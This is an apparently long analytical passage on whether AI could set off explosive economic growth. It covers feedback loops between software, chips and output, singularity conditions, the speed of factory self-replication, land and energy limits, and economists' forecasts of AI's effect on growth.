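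It is also possible that capability only appears to be ahead. In the model, AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% on different kinds of work, and METR's tests of judgement, suggest that the kind of task matters too.

As a rough check, Anthropic's figures show that the share of work AI did not do by itself fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a rate of about 50% a year. Tadepalli's figures imply a fall of about 92% a year while chips are also becoming more plentiful. With the slower rate and everything else unchanged, capability returns would be just under 1. Five months at one company is very little evidence, and companies may take time to hand over work that AI can already do, but this result makes the large gap between capability and efficiency look much less certain.

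A faster trend could affect the efficiency estimate too. Tadepalli's simulations treat growth in time horizons and growth in efficiency as unrelated, but one software improvement may raise both. If so, longer horizons would be a sign that efficiency was also growing faster. Research effort would then also grow faster, because AI would add to the staff's work. If AI doubled each employee's research output in a year, on top of the usual growth in staff, total effort would rise about 4.7-fold. To keep efficiency returns at 1 in the long run, efficiency would have to grow just as fast, at almost twice Tadepalli's estimated rate.

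## What happens when software, chips and the wider economy speed each other up?

A software explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips, and the estimates of r put it close to the threshold. But AI could help design better chips, and if it made the economy richer, companies could afford more of them. In a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combined these effects in one growth model and found that growth can become superexponential even if AI does only a small share of the work.

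In their model, the amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how many chips there are and how many calculations each chip performs. More AI labour then feeds back in several ways:

- AI researchers improve software, so the same chips can run more AI researchers.
- They also design better chips, which run still more AI researchers, including those who work on software.
- AI workers raise output, both by producing goods and services and by inventing things that make the whole economy more productive. A richer economy spends more on chips.

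### Two technologies that help each other

Two technologies can accelerate together even if neither could do so alone. Suppose AI does all the research on software and on chip design, and the number of chips is fixed. Suppose also that λ is 0.6 and β is 1 in both fields, so r is 0.6. If software alone improved, its growth rate would be proportional to S^0.6/S, where S is software efficiency, so each doubling would take 32% longer than the last.

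Now let chip quality, H, improve as well. The AI workforce is proportional to S·H, and the growth rates become

growth rate of S = k·(S·H)^0.6 / S = k·H^0.6 / S^0.4

growth rate of H = k·(S·H)^0.6 / H = k·S^0.6 / H^0.4

If software and chips improve in step, both growth rates are proportional to S^0.2, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. Ideas in each field still get harder to find at the same rate as before. But better chips provide more software researchers without using up software ideas, and better software does the same for chip design.

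Software and chips each have to help the other. If better software did nothing for chip design, progress in chips would slow down, and software would eventually slow down too. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on an earlier version of the model, gives a general test for such systems. In this example, the test is whether the product of the two exponents that speed progress up (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) is larger than the product of the two that slow it down (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Adding the two values of r gives the same answer, since 0.6 + 0.6 is above 1.

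### Following one doubling of AI labour

The full model works the same way, except that AI does only some of the tasks. Let f_S be the share of tasks that AI does in software research, f_H the share in chip research, f_A the share in research for the rest of the economy and f_Y the share in producing goods and services. Suppose AI labour doubles while the number of people stays the same.

1. If AI does a fifth of software research, doubling AI labour raises research effort by a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%. With r at 1 for software, efficiency eventually rises by the same amount. Software therefore contributes 1·f_S doublings.
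2. Chip research works the same way, but with r at about 5, so it contributes 5·f_H doublings.
3. General research has an r of about 0.32. Better technology also lets the economy build more machines, which raises output further. With labour's share of output at 60%, this extra investment turns 0.32 into 0.32/0.6, or 0.53, so general research contributes 0.53·f_A doublings.
4. In production, AI workers raise output directly, and the economy again builds more machines. Together these contribute 1·f_Y doublings.

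The extra output buys more chips, because the model assumes that the economy spends a fixed share of its output on them. All four contributions therefore add to AI labour. If they come to more than one doubling, AI labour has grown by more than the increase that started the process, and growth accelerates. The condition is

1·f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A + 1·f_Y > 1

The thresholds follow by simple division.

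| Where AI does some of the tasks | Calculation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 1/7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 1/6 | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 1/5 | 20% |
| Software research alone | 1/1 | 100% |
| Production alone | 1/1 | 100% |
| General research alone | 1/0.53 | Not possible |

At 100%, software research reaches the threshold but doesn't exceed it, so it would grow exponentially. The same is true of production, which matches the earlier result that machines building machines with fixed technology give steady growth.

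Even in this model, AI labour could grow hyperbolically while output grew at its usual pace. This would happen if AI did just over 17% of software and chip research but no other work.

Growth also rises well before the threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a non-technical summary of the work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, estimates that AI doing 8% of tasks would double long-run growth. The effect strengthens quickly because each round of extra AI labour produces another, smaller round, and the rounds shrink more slowly as the total in the condition approaches 1. By the same reasoning, AI doing 12% of tasks everywhere would raise long-run growth about ninefold.

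### How much depends on chips

Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the total when AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, so the low thresholds depend mostly on chip research having an r of 5. Bloom and colleagues estimated that value from Moore's law, the doubling of transistor numbers about every two years. Phillips and Korinek (2026) say in *Will AI transform economic growth?* that keeping up this pace has required about 8% more researchers every year, which implies an r of roughly 4.5. Epoch AI reports a value of 5.2, based on graphics chip prices between 2006 and 2022.

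The next table shows the thresholds for lower returns. The value of 3 counts the human thinking in chip research but not the equipment.

| r for chip research | Everywhere equally | Software and chip research | Chip research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |

Past returns may be a poor guide, because some experts think current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits. But even if r fell to 1, the threshold would be well short of full automation. The low thresholds are therefore fairly robust to mistakes about chips, if the rest of the model is right.

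### A singularity in six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. It reaches a singularity within six years. They describe the calculation as illustrative and back-of-the-envelope.

A little automation outside software is enough because full automation of software research already contributes exactly 1, the threshold for accelerating growth. The 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.33, with 0.25 of that coming from chip research. If r for software were 0.8, close to the estimate for chess programs, the total would still be 1.13. If r were below about 0.67, growth would not accelerate.

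The date of the singularity depends on the starting growth rates. In equations of this type, halving all of them doubles the time to the singularity, so six years would become twelve. Recent growth rates are a doubtful starting point. Davidson and colleagues note that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate it would grow about 1,250-fold in six years. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two and a half years, spending on chips would have to rise about 240-fold. From the $200 billion that Epoch AI uses as a rough figure for 2024, spending would reach about $47 trillion a year, over 40% of current world output.

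The recent growth in computing has therefore come largely from companies spending a larger share of their money on chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. In the growth model, the share of output spent on chips is fixed, so the feedback loops would have to replace this source of growth. They might if they were strong enough early on, but the recent trend is not evidence that they are.

The word "singularity" is also misleading, because output would change little for most of the six years. With AI doing 5% of general research and production, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would eventually make output about 1.7 times as large, and a millionfold increase about 2.9 times as large. Nearly all of the explosive growth would come at the end, when the equations are least believable.

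A ceiling on technology would probably prevent it altogether. Suppose software could improve 10,000-fold and computing per dollar 100,000-fold, roughly Epoch AI's default limits. If AI still did only 5% of the work outside software, output would end up less than six times as large. AI that had improved so much could probably do far more than 5% of other work, and output could then grow much more. But that growth would depend on continued automation, which the simulation leaves out.

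### A race between automation and bottlenecks

All of these results assume that AI labour can easily make up for a shortage of human labour, because the model sets σ to 1. If AI does 13% of tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour has the same effect as multiplying the whole workforce by 2.5, and a millionfold increase has the same effect as multiplying it by six. The effect has no upper limit as AI labour grows. If σ were 0.5 instead, it could never exceed the effect of a 32% larger workforce.

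Historical evidence suggests that a σ of 1 is too high. With a σ of 1, every task that machines took over would move a matching share of income from workers to the owners of machines. By Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and four-fifths in 2023, so labour's share of income should have fallen from about two-thirds to one-fifth. Yet the growth model itself uses a labour share of 60% today.

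Davidson, Halperin and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, and they add them to the model. Each additional AI worker then contributes less than the last, an effect they call "endogenous dampening", but they find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

The formula for research output at σ = 0.5, given earlier for AI research, shows how fast this has to be. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks, with about as much AI labour on each as there is human labour on each of the others. At first, a 1% increase in AI labour raises total effort by 0.13%. After AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% increase raises total effort by only 0.015%. If the same decline happened in every sector, the total in the explosion condition would fall from about 1 to 0.11, and the acceleration would die out.

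To keep the effect at 0.13%, AI has to do a growing share of the tasks.

| AI labour compared with the start | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 32% |
| 100 times | 60% |
| 1,000 times | 83% |
| 10,000 times | 94% |

In the long run, every tenfold increase in AI labour requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink by a factor of about three. The stock of computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that software has cut the computing needed for a given performance by about two-thirds each year since 2012. If both trends applied to running AI workers, AI labour would grow tenfold a year. AI's share of tasks would then have to rise from 13% to 83% in three years. If AI labour only doubled each year, the same rise would take about ten years. But in an explosion AI labour would grow faster and faster,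 so automation would have to speed up as well.

In a typical year since 1950, machines replaced people in 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing across the wider economy. The table shows that tenfold growth would require 22% in its first year. But AI research could keep accelerating for a while if the share of work left to people kept falling by about 50% a year, as it recently did at Anthropic. There is no comparable evidence for production or for chip research, which supplies most of the feedback in the model.

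The weak-link version therefore gives much less support to explosive economic growth than the 13% threshold suggests. Davidson and colleagues call their result "a statement about possibility".

### The odds for each loop

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, estimated how likely each part of the AI supply chain is to sustain acceleration after full automation. They separated chip technology, which is mostly design and research, from chip production, which also needs robots to build factories and their machinery.

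| Loop | Their view of r | Chance it accelerates alone | Chance it accelerates together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 or slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Well above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, the estimate of r starts at about 3 and is doubled because better chips can train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it. It is then reduced to about 4 because some of the easier ideas will be gone, and adjusted again to account for the experts who expect chip progress to run into physical limits.

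For chip production, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill rely on the familiar argument that growth accelerates when machines both build more machines and improve their own technology. Scarce raw materials could counteract this, but they argue that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

The values of r add up when the loops run together, as in the two-technology example, so each additional loop raises the chance of acceleration. The estimates are 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. If the outcomes for the loops were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain acceleration by itself would be 83% and 97%, respectively. The estimates are lower because the same problem could weaken every loop. For example, more intelligent AI might not speed up research much if experiments were the main constraint.

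These odds are judgements in what Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They also do not independently support the 2026 growth model, since Davidson worked on both and both rely on similar chip data. The ranking of the loops is more convincing than the percentages. The evidence that r is above 1 is better for chips than for software, and robots that can copy themselves need no new ideas to reach exponential growth. However, a loop that is more likely to accelerate is not necessarily faster, and building factories takes much longer than changing software.

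### Epoch AI's larger model

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of the world economy, which includes weak links, investment decisions and the cost of expanding chip production. It repeats the following cycle:

1. A planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary machinery, chips, and research on chips and software, choosing whatever gives people the most valuable consumption over time.
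2. Chips and software together determine how much effective compute is available, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software.
3. Some of it trains AI, which allows AI to do more tasks. The rest runs AI workers on the tasks that AI can already do.
4. AI workers, people and machinery produce output, and the planner invests part of it in the next round.

Under the default settings, AI can initially do about 10% of tasks, and it can do all of them once a training run uses 10^36.5 effective operations, roughly 60 billion times as many as the largest run at the start of 2025. The default σ is about 0.61, so tasks still done by humans limit output. Expanding chip production quickly is also expensive. By Epoch AI's formula, adding as much computing power in one year as already exists costs ten times as much as it would if factories could expand without difficulty.

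In Epoch AI's model, unlike that of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI workers do not do research. Better chips and software come from research spending, and general technology does not improve. Growth accelerates mainly because AI lets the economy buy more labour. Including automated research would probably make growth faster.

Even so, the default simulations produce the very fast growth from partial automation mentioned earlier. Epoch AI then added three obstacles to the simulations at once: companies invest less in research because they capture only part of its benefits, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. Simulated growth still reached 12% when AI did 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

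This is useful evidence that weak links need not stop a large acceleration while automation is advancing. But the model assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, including physical ones, without robots, which is much of what sceptics dispute. Epoch AI recommends using the results to understand how parts of the economy affect one another, not as precise forecasts.

The model's investment and growth figures are a good reason to follow that advice. In the launch post for Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), its developers said the default model is unrealistic in immediately putting 20% of world output into AI. A later simulation put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion total planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Epoch AI also considers the default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

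The model's initial AI investment falls from 24% of world output to 15% if companies capture less of the benefit of research and investors are unsure how far automation will go. That is still far above the actual level. Epoch AI suggests that investors may be spending too little, but accepts that they may see problems the model leaves out, such as the cost of robots or future regulation. If investors are too cautious, early successes could persuade them to spend more, and growth could catch up with the model's predictions. But if they are right about the obstacles, more spending would not produce that growth.

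## How do time, materials and physical limits shape an explosion?

In most of the growth models so far, feedback is smooth and immediate, as if a better AI system began improving itself at once. In practice, AI companies have to train each new model, and chip makers have to build each new factory, before it can contribute to the next round of improvement. The length of these rounds affects both the shape of an explosion and its top speed.

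### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the general growth equation, where the growth rate is a power of the quantity's size, any superexponential path reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that this comes from using a power. A different equation behaves differently:

dA/dt = k·A·log A

The percentage growth rate here is k·log A, which rises slowly as A grows. Log A grows exponentially. If log A doubles every five years and A starts at 10, then A is 100 after five years, 10,000 after ten, 100 million after 15 and 10^16 after 20. This growth is called double exponential, and it eventually exceeds any exponential, but A is still finite at every date.

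A growth equation of the form dA/dt = f(A) has a singularity if A reaches infinity in a finite time. The time A takes to rise by a small amount dA is dA/f(A), and adding up these times as A goes to infinity gives the total. The total is finite for f(A) = A^(1+ε) with any ε above 0, but infinite for f(A) = A·log A.

Growth could take this form if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to the hyperbolic kind because it avoids infinity. Ord considers it a narrow case in smooth models, since a little duplication of effort would prevent it. But when improvement comes in separate rounds, superexponential growth without a singularity is the normal case.

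### Why a singularity needs ever-shorter rounds

Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time. The proof that it has to shrink towards zero takes four steps:

1. Each round improves AI by a finite amount, however large.
2. After any finite number of rounds, AI's capability is therefore still finite. To reach infinity by some date, infinitely many rounds have to finish before it.
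3. If no round can take less than a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, so capability is finite at every date.
4. The rounds must therefore keep getting shorter, fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.

If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's series, and the first takes six months, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to fit into a finite time. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the eight after that, and so on, so the total has no limit.

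The total gain must also grow without limit, but this requirement is much weaker. Gaining one point per round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough. The table compares rounds of fixed length that bring huge gains with rounds that halve in length and bring modest gains.

| Month | Six-month rounds, each squaring capability | Halving rounds, each doubling capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
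| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 10.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 | 16 | Infinite |
| 24 | 65,536 | – |
| 36 | 18 billion billion | – |

The halving rounds quickly become absurd. The twelfth would take about two hours and the twenty-fourth less than two seconds.

With six-month rounds, the doubling time still falls towards zero, because each round contains twice as many doublings as the one before. So falling doubling times are evidence of superexponential growth, but not of an approaching singularity. Ord gives the example of AI that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, growth would be superexponential but would never reach infinity.

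Hardly anyone expects infinite growth, so the proof refutes few actual forecasts. The rounds in the table stay the same length, yet they produce more growth in three years than any physical process could sustain. Forecasters therefore need to know how short a round can get and how much it can achieve. Ord adds that returns measured over a limited period, such as estimates of r, can't show whether growth will reach a singularity, because later changes can make up for a weak start or undo a strong one.

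### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum, and each round still improves AI by the same proportion, an explosion would pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is superexponential.
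3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

Suppose each round of improvement doubles AI's capability. The first round takes eight months, and each later one is 20% shorter until rounds reach a minimum of one month. The first ten rounds take about three years and increase capability about 1,000-fold. After that, each round takes one month, so capability grows about 4,000-fold a year until it nears its ceiling. Without the minimum, capability would become infinite in month 40. A hyperbola fitted to the first three years would match them well but overestimate later growth.

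The ceiling in the last phase could be much lower than writers on superintelligence tend to assume. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Ord lists several limits that might apply sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its hardware inefficiently. Training data may also lack knowledge that people never put into words. An explosion could stall at one of these limits, so explosions with different starting points might end at different levels. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* accepts that software, chip technology and chip production will all reach limits eventually.

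AI progress could be hard to manage even if the growth curve kept the same shape. Ord notes that if automation simply made everything happen ten times as fast, we would make a decade's progress every year.

### Which rounds can get shorter?

The loops in AI development differ enormously in length.

| Loop | Time for one round | How it could get shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions | Seconds to hours | It is already short |
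| Training a new model | Three months or more | More efficient training, or improving an existing model instead |
| Building a chip factory | Years | Construction by robots around the clock |
| Inventing a successor to today's chip-printing machines | Decades | More and faster research, though prototypes take time to build and test |

The shortest feedback loops probably can't sustain an explosion on their own. An AI system could redesign its own tools and instructions many times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly while the model itself stays the same.

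Training is the loop that matters most for a software explosion. If every generation of models needed a new three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year. Chan and colleagues describe two ways around this limit. Companies can keep improving a model after its initial training, and better algorithms can reach the same capability with less training. If algorithms became four times as efficient, a company could train an equally good model in about three weeks or a better one in three months, but it couldn't use the full gain for both. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either method could go.

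Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic about slow loops, arguing that AI will speed up the fastest loops first and that the resulting progress will help shorten the others. Forethought also thinks the slowest steps often contribute little. In chip technology, for example, chip design seems to matter more than basic materials science. This is plausible for research, much of which happens on computers, but less so for factories, which new designs still need. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

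### When infinity means 100%

Some measures of AI can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. Its time horizon is about 69 hours if that chance is 1%, about 690 hours if it is 0.1%, and infinite if it is zero. An increase in hourly reliability from 99.9% to 100% is therefore enough to produce what looks like a singularity.

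Ord therefore warns against treating a runaway time horizon as a sign of unlimited intelligence. Such a horizon would show perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the model might still be uncreative or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. The horizon also measures how long a model can keep working, not how fast it works, so a longer horizon need not shorten the next round of development.

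Taking the logarithm of a measure, by contrast, does not remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit, its logarithm does too. But taking the logarithm can make superexponential growth look exponential, as the A·log A example shows.

### How fast could factories copy themselves?

In the physical economy, a round consists of machines making more machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated how fast this could happen. He used US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

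The method comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. It finds the mix of industries that would expand fastest if all output went into building more capacity. In a one-industry version, if $100 worth of machines makes $70 worth of additional machines a year, and the new machines immediately start making more, the stock of machines doubles in about a year.

Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that technology does not otherwise improve. A $30,000 robot working around the clock would replace labour worth about $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. The table adds one obstacle at a time, assuming that factories run day and night.

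| What the estimate includes | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 134% |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 120% |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 101% |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 80% |
| Some output going to consumers | 26 months | 38% |

If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the 11 months in the second row become about 18.

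These rates are very high, but without technological progress they stay constant, so growth is only exponential. They also measure physical output, not GWP. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder declines to convert one into the other because prices would change too much. The last row therefore doesn't show that GWP growth would pass the 30% threshold.

Today's economy could not start at this pace because machinery makes up only about 1% of output, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing mix. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, growing by about 19% and then 41% a year.

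Leading-edge chips may be a tighter constraint than these figures suggest. In a comment on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that chipmaking is so complex, and its lead times so long, that it could hold back other industries even with unlimited money. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, but had not studied the question in detail. The objection is a good one, because an input can be a bottleneck even if it makes up a small share of costs.

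The estimate also depends on full automation. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little idea of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, saying that people who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen.

### Delays matter more as growth speeds up

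The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model of why physical growth resists acceleration. If new machines start work T years after the economy makes them, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a·e^(−g·T)

where a is the growth rate without any delay. Suppose machines could double every year without a delay, but there is a delay of six months. Doubling then takes about 16 months. If the machines become ten times as productive, they could double every five weeks without the delay, but with it they need about 16 weeks. Another tenfold gain cuts this to seven weeks, instead of under four days. At high speeds, shortening the delay is worth more than improving the machines. Ord notes that with a fixed delay of this kind, growth can be superexponential but can't reach a singularity.

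Some delays are easy to cut. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could cut the usual time to between three and six months. Other delays have a physical minimum, because concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and new chip factories need time to raise the share of chips that work. But even if every new building came into use two years late, Binder's economy would grow by more than 60% a year.

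Binder estimates that output could double every four to eight months using only current or past methods. Robots need no offices, and machines can be cheaper and less durable if the economy will soon outgrow them. Some manufacturing methods from 1947 would be better than modern ones because they use more labour and less equipment.

Better technology might allow faster growth. The fourth part of the series considers how long an energy system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. Today's solar panels take about a year, which limits how fast a solar-powered economy can grow. Binder's design, which combines batteries and power lines with thin plastic panels that last only one year, would take about ten days. Including factories and delays, energy supply would allow a doubling time of between about ten days and a month.

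This upper limit accounts only for energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips could be harder to multiply. It also relies on solar materials and battery parts that nobody has yet proved at scale. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says its writers could think of only one public example of work estimating what abundant AI labour would need to build a specific technology, which was Binder's work on energy. Other writers point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence about machines.

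Experiments have minimum times too. An AI researcher can test a change to software quickly, but Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower and more expensive to get. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, a million AI researchers can't finish it sooner. They may be able to design better trials and run more of them at once, which would produce more results from each round of trials, but each round would still take five years.

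### How far land, energy and minerals would stretch

Erdil and Besiroglu compare the resources the economy uses now with those available on Earth. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. The sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 1,000 times as much energy as people use, or more if Binder's lower figure for energy use is correct. Binder's estimate of the energy available counts only what panels could deliver. Covering all the land on Earth with the thin panels would supply 6,000 terawatts, compared with about 18 terawatts of world energy use today.

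| Limit, if each unit of output keeps using as much as now | Room for growth | Time to reach it at 30% a year | Time if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All habitable land built up | 67-fold | 16 years | 6 years |
| Solar panels on all land | 330-fold | 22 years | 8 years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1,100-fold | 27 years | 10 years |

People would presumably stop well before they paved every farm and forest. But a more efficient economy could produce more from the same land and energy.

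Some minerals would run short sooner than others. Binder's thin solar panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium once they produced roughly five times today's energy supply, though seawater also contains iodine and other panel designs might avoid caesium. Copper would last until panels covered much of the land. Costlier mining would slow growth only slightly, since mining is about 1% of economic output.

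Oil is a more serious problem. According to Binder, a fourfold expansion of the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy switched entirely to solar or nuclear power, it would take about a year and a half to double, not counting delays and consumption. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

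Waste heat sets another limit. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. DSHR's Blog (2026) explains that fossil fuels and nuclear fusion add new heat to the planet, whereas solar power uses sunlight that would have warmed it anyway. If nuclear power supplied 100 times today's energy, the extra heat would average about 3.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that at the present growth rate, energy use would increase ten-thousandfold in about 400 years and exceed all the sunlight striking the Earth. At 30% a year, the same increase would take 35 years.

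### Would these limits prevent explosive growth or only end it?

Technosphere's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) concludes that physical constraints rule out explosive economic growth, and that greater efficiency won't help because people respond to it by using more. The paper gives a sound reason to think that growth in energy use must stop, but it doesn't show that economic growth must stay below 30% until then. At that rate, the economy could expand for 16 years before it ran out of land, even if efficiency never improved.

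A ceiling on output prevents explosive growth if the economy reaches it before growth rises to 30%. In the hyperbolic examples that started at 3% growth, output had to rise tenfold to reach 30% growth with ε at 1, and 100-fold with ε at 0.5. A ceiling at 67 times today's output would cut the first explosion short and prevent the second. In the earlier example with automated research and scarce land, growth reached 30% when output was 40 times its starting level, so the same ceiling would allow only about two more years of explosive growth. Binder's economy speeds up after one or two doublings, so it could double four or five more times before reaching the ceiling.

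Growth has become about 30 times faster since the early agricultural era, and one major bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped responding to output. From this history, Erdil and Besiroglu first estimated, roughly, a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times faster again. They settled on a much lower figure, partly because China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, and reached 15% in some years, without help from AI. But one past bottleneck is very little to base a probability on, and China was copying technology and equipment that already existed elsewhere. Their comparison of resources is better evidence, and it suggests that land and energy are unlikely to stop an explosion that starts quickly but could easily stop one that builds up slowly.

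## What growth do economists, AI developers and forecasters expect?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade or so range from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 forecasts that banks, official bodies and academic economists published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 points a year. The other two come from growth models in which AI eventually does every task, and growth reaches about 18% and 30% a year.

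In most of the lower forecasts, AI gives output a one-off boost by making some tasks cheaper. Output rises over ten years or so, and growth then returns to roughly its old rate. For example, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035 but only 3.7% by 2075. It expects AI's contribution to annual growth to peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade.

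A few forecasts include a lasting increase in the growth rate. The economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek suggested in 2023 that AI could raise productivity by 18% over ten years and, by helping people invent things, permanently add one percentage point to annual growth. Productivity would then nearly double in 20 years instead of rising by a third, but its growth would still be exponential rather than hyperbolic.

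### One formula and two very different answers

Two of the best-known forecasts, both from 2024, differ by a factor of ten. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by about 0.07% a year over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.68% a year. Both forecasts use the same formula, which multiplies four numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the numbers used in each.

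| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in costs on the automated tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Nearly half of the difference comes from the first row, which is about what AI can do. Acemoglu took the 20% from a 2023 study of language models, and some of the estimate already looks dated. Multiplying the first two rows gives 4.6%, the share of all tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to take on within ten years. The Anthropic Institute, a research group at the AI company Anthropic, has three scenarios for 2030, and AI affects 4% of tasks in the lowest one.

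Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by assuming it would raise productivity as much as earlier technologies did. AI would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched the computer boom in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s.

The formula could not produce explosive growth even with the highest possible inputs. If AI could do every task, firms adopted it everywhere and it cut labour costs to zero, the formula would give a productivity gain of about 60%, or 4.8% a year for ten years. It leaves out the two feedback loops behind predictions of explosive growth, in which a richer economy could build more machines and AI could do research. The formula is reasonable for estimating the effect of modest automation over a decade, but its small results are not evidence against explosive growth after AGI.

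### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. They say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The figures in the table are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI where they could | 20% | 40% | 60% |
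| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% because AI takes over cognitive work very quickly and the economy builds 56% more capital to go with it, not because research explodes. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, because physical tasks still slow research down and the model leaves out some ways research and automation could speed each other up. Korinek and colleagues point out that the model cannot produce a singularity.

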